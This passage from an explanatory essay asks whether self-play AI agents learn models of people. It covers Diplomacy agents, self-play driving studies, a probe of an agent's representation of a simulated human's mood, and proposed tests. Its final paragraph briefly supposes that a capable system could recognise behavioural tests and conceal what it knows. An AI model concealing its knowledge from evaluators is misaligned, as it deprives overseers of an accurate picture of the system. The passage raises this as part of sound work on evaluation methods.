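DORA did very well among its own copies but was slightly below average among agents with human-like play. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) reports a similar gap in a mixed population of programs, where a retrained DORA scored 13% and a retrained human-initialised agent scored 20%.

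The last two rows of the table show that DORA lacked a model of unfamiliar players in general, not only of people. Separate runs of DORA had apparently learned different conventions, and neither run could play well against the other's. DORA's scores came from games against programs, so they are only indirect evidence about human opponents.

Recent work on driving suggests that a little information about people can correct such problems. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) trained simulated drivers for about 63 years of simulated time, rewarding them for reaching their destination and penalizing them for crashing or leaving the road. When these drivers met recorded human traffic, they caused a collision in 2.1% of scenes. The rate fell to 0.7% when the researchers added a penalty for departing from the behavior of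 a network that imitated 30 minutes of human driving. At ten actions per second, 30 minutes is 18,000 actions, compared with 20 billion steps of simulated training.

The recorded cars could not react to the agent, so this is an incomplete test of cooperation. Even the agents trained without the 30 minutes of data used some information from people, because their roads, starting positions and destinations came from recordings of real traffic.

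*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes another set of driving agents trained without human driving data. They ignored stop signs and relied too much on other vehicles to cooperate. A stop sign has no physical effect on a car, so an agent has no reason to obey it unless its reward, its training data or the other drivers provide a reason.

### How to detect a human model

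These failures show that particular agents had no useful model of people, but not that data-free training always prevents one. Carroll's agents were small and trained in one kitchen at a time, with only similar agents as partners. A more capable system that trained with many kinds of partner might learn a general ability to work out what others want, and apply it to people soon after meeting them. The XLand agent took a small step in this direction when it learned to lead another player after a little extra training.

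An agent's behaviour can also suggest that it knows more or less about people than it does. It may cooperate well by following general habits, or it may have information about people that it doesn't use. Researchers therefore also use a *probe*, a small classifier trained to predict a particular fact from the network's internal activity.

Wichers (2020), in *RL agents Implicitly Learning Human Preferences*, trained an agent in a grid world with a simulated human. The agent earned rewards by collecting apples. If it took too many, the human became angry and took some back. The agent could prevent the human from taking apples back by switching on an electric fence, but running the fence reduced its reward. To do well, the agent had to recognise when the human was about to become angry.

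A probe trained on 50 examples then predicted whether the human was content. Wichers measured its accuracy as the probability that it ranks a random "content" case above a random "not content" case, so guessing scores 0.5. The probe scored 0.93 from the agent's internal activity and 0.80 from the image of the grid. In a control version, the agent lost nothing when the human took apples, and a probe of that agent's activity scored only 0.79.

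The control suggests that the agent learned to represent the human's mood because the mood affected its reward, and not just because any trained network extracts useful features from images. But Wichers's simulated human was a short program with a simple rule for getting angry, and a high score does not prove that the agent used the information the probe found.

Several other tests could make the evidence stronger:

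- **Prediction of mistakes.** Ask whether the system predicts human moves better than an equally skilled system that has never encountered people, especially where people tend to go wrong.
- **False beliefs.** Move an object while a person is not looking. A system that represents beliefs should expect the person to search in the old place.
- **Intervention.** Change the internal activity that seems to represent a person's mood or belief, and see whether the system's decisions change accordingly.
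- **Speed of learning.** Give the system a few examples of human behaviour and compare how fast it learns from them with how fast it learns about an unfamiliar program.

A negative result would be weak evidence in each case, because a probe detects only what its designers thought to look for. A system that models its testers well enough might also recognise the behavioural tests and conceal what it knows. Probes of internal activity depend less on the system's cooperation, but someone has to label their training examples, and real people's beliefs and preferences are much harder to label than the mood of Wichers's simulated human.
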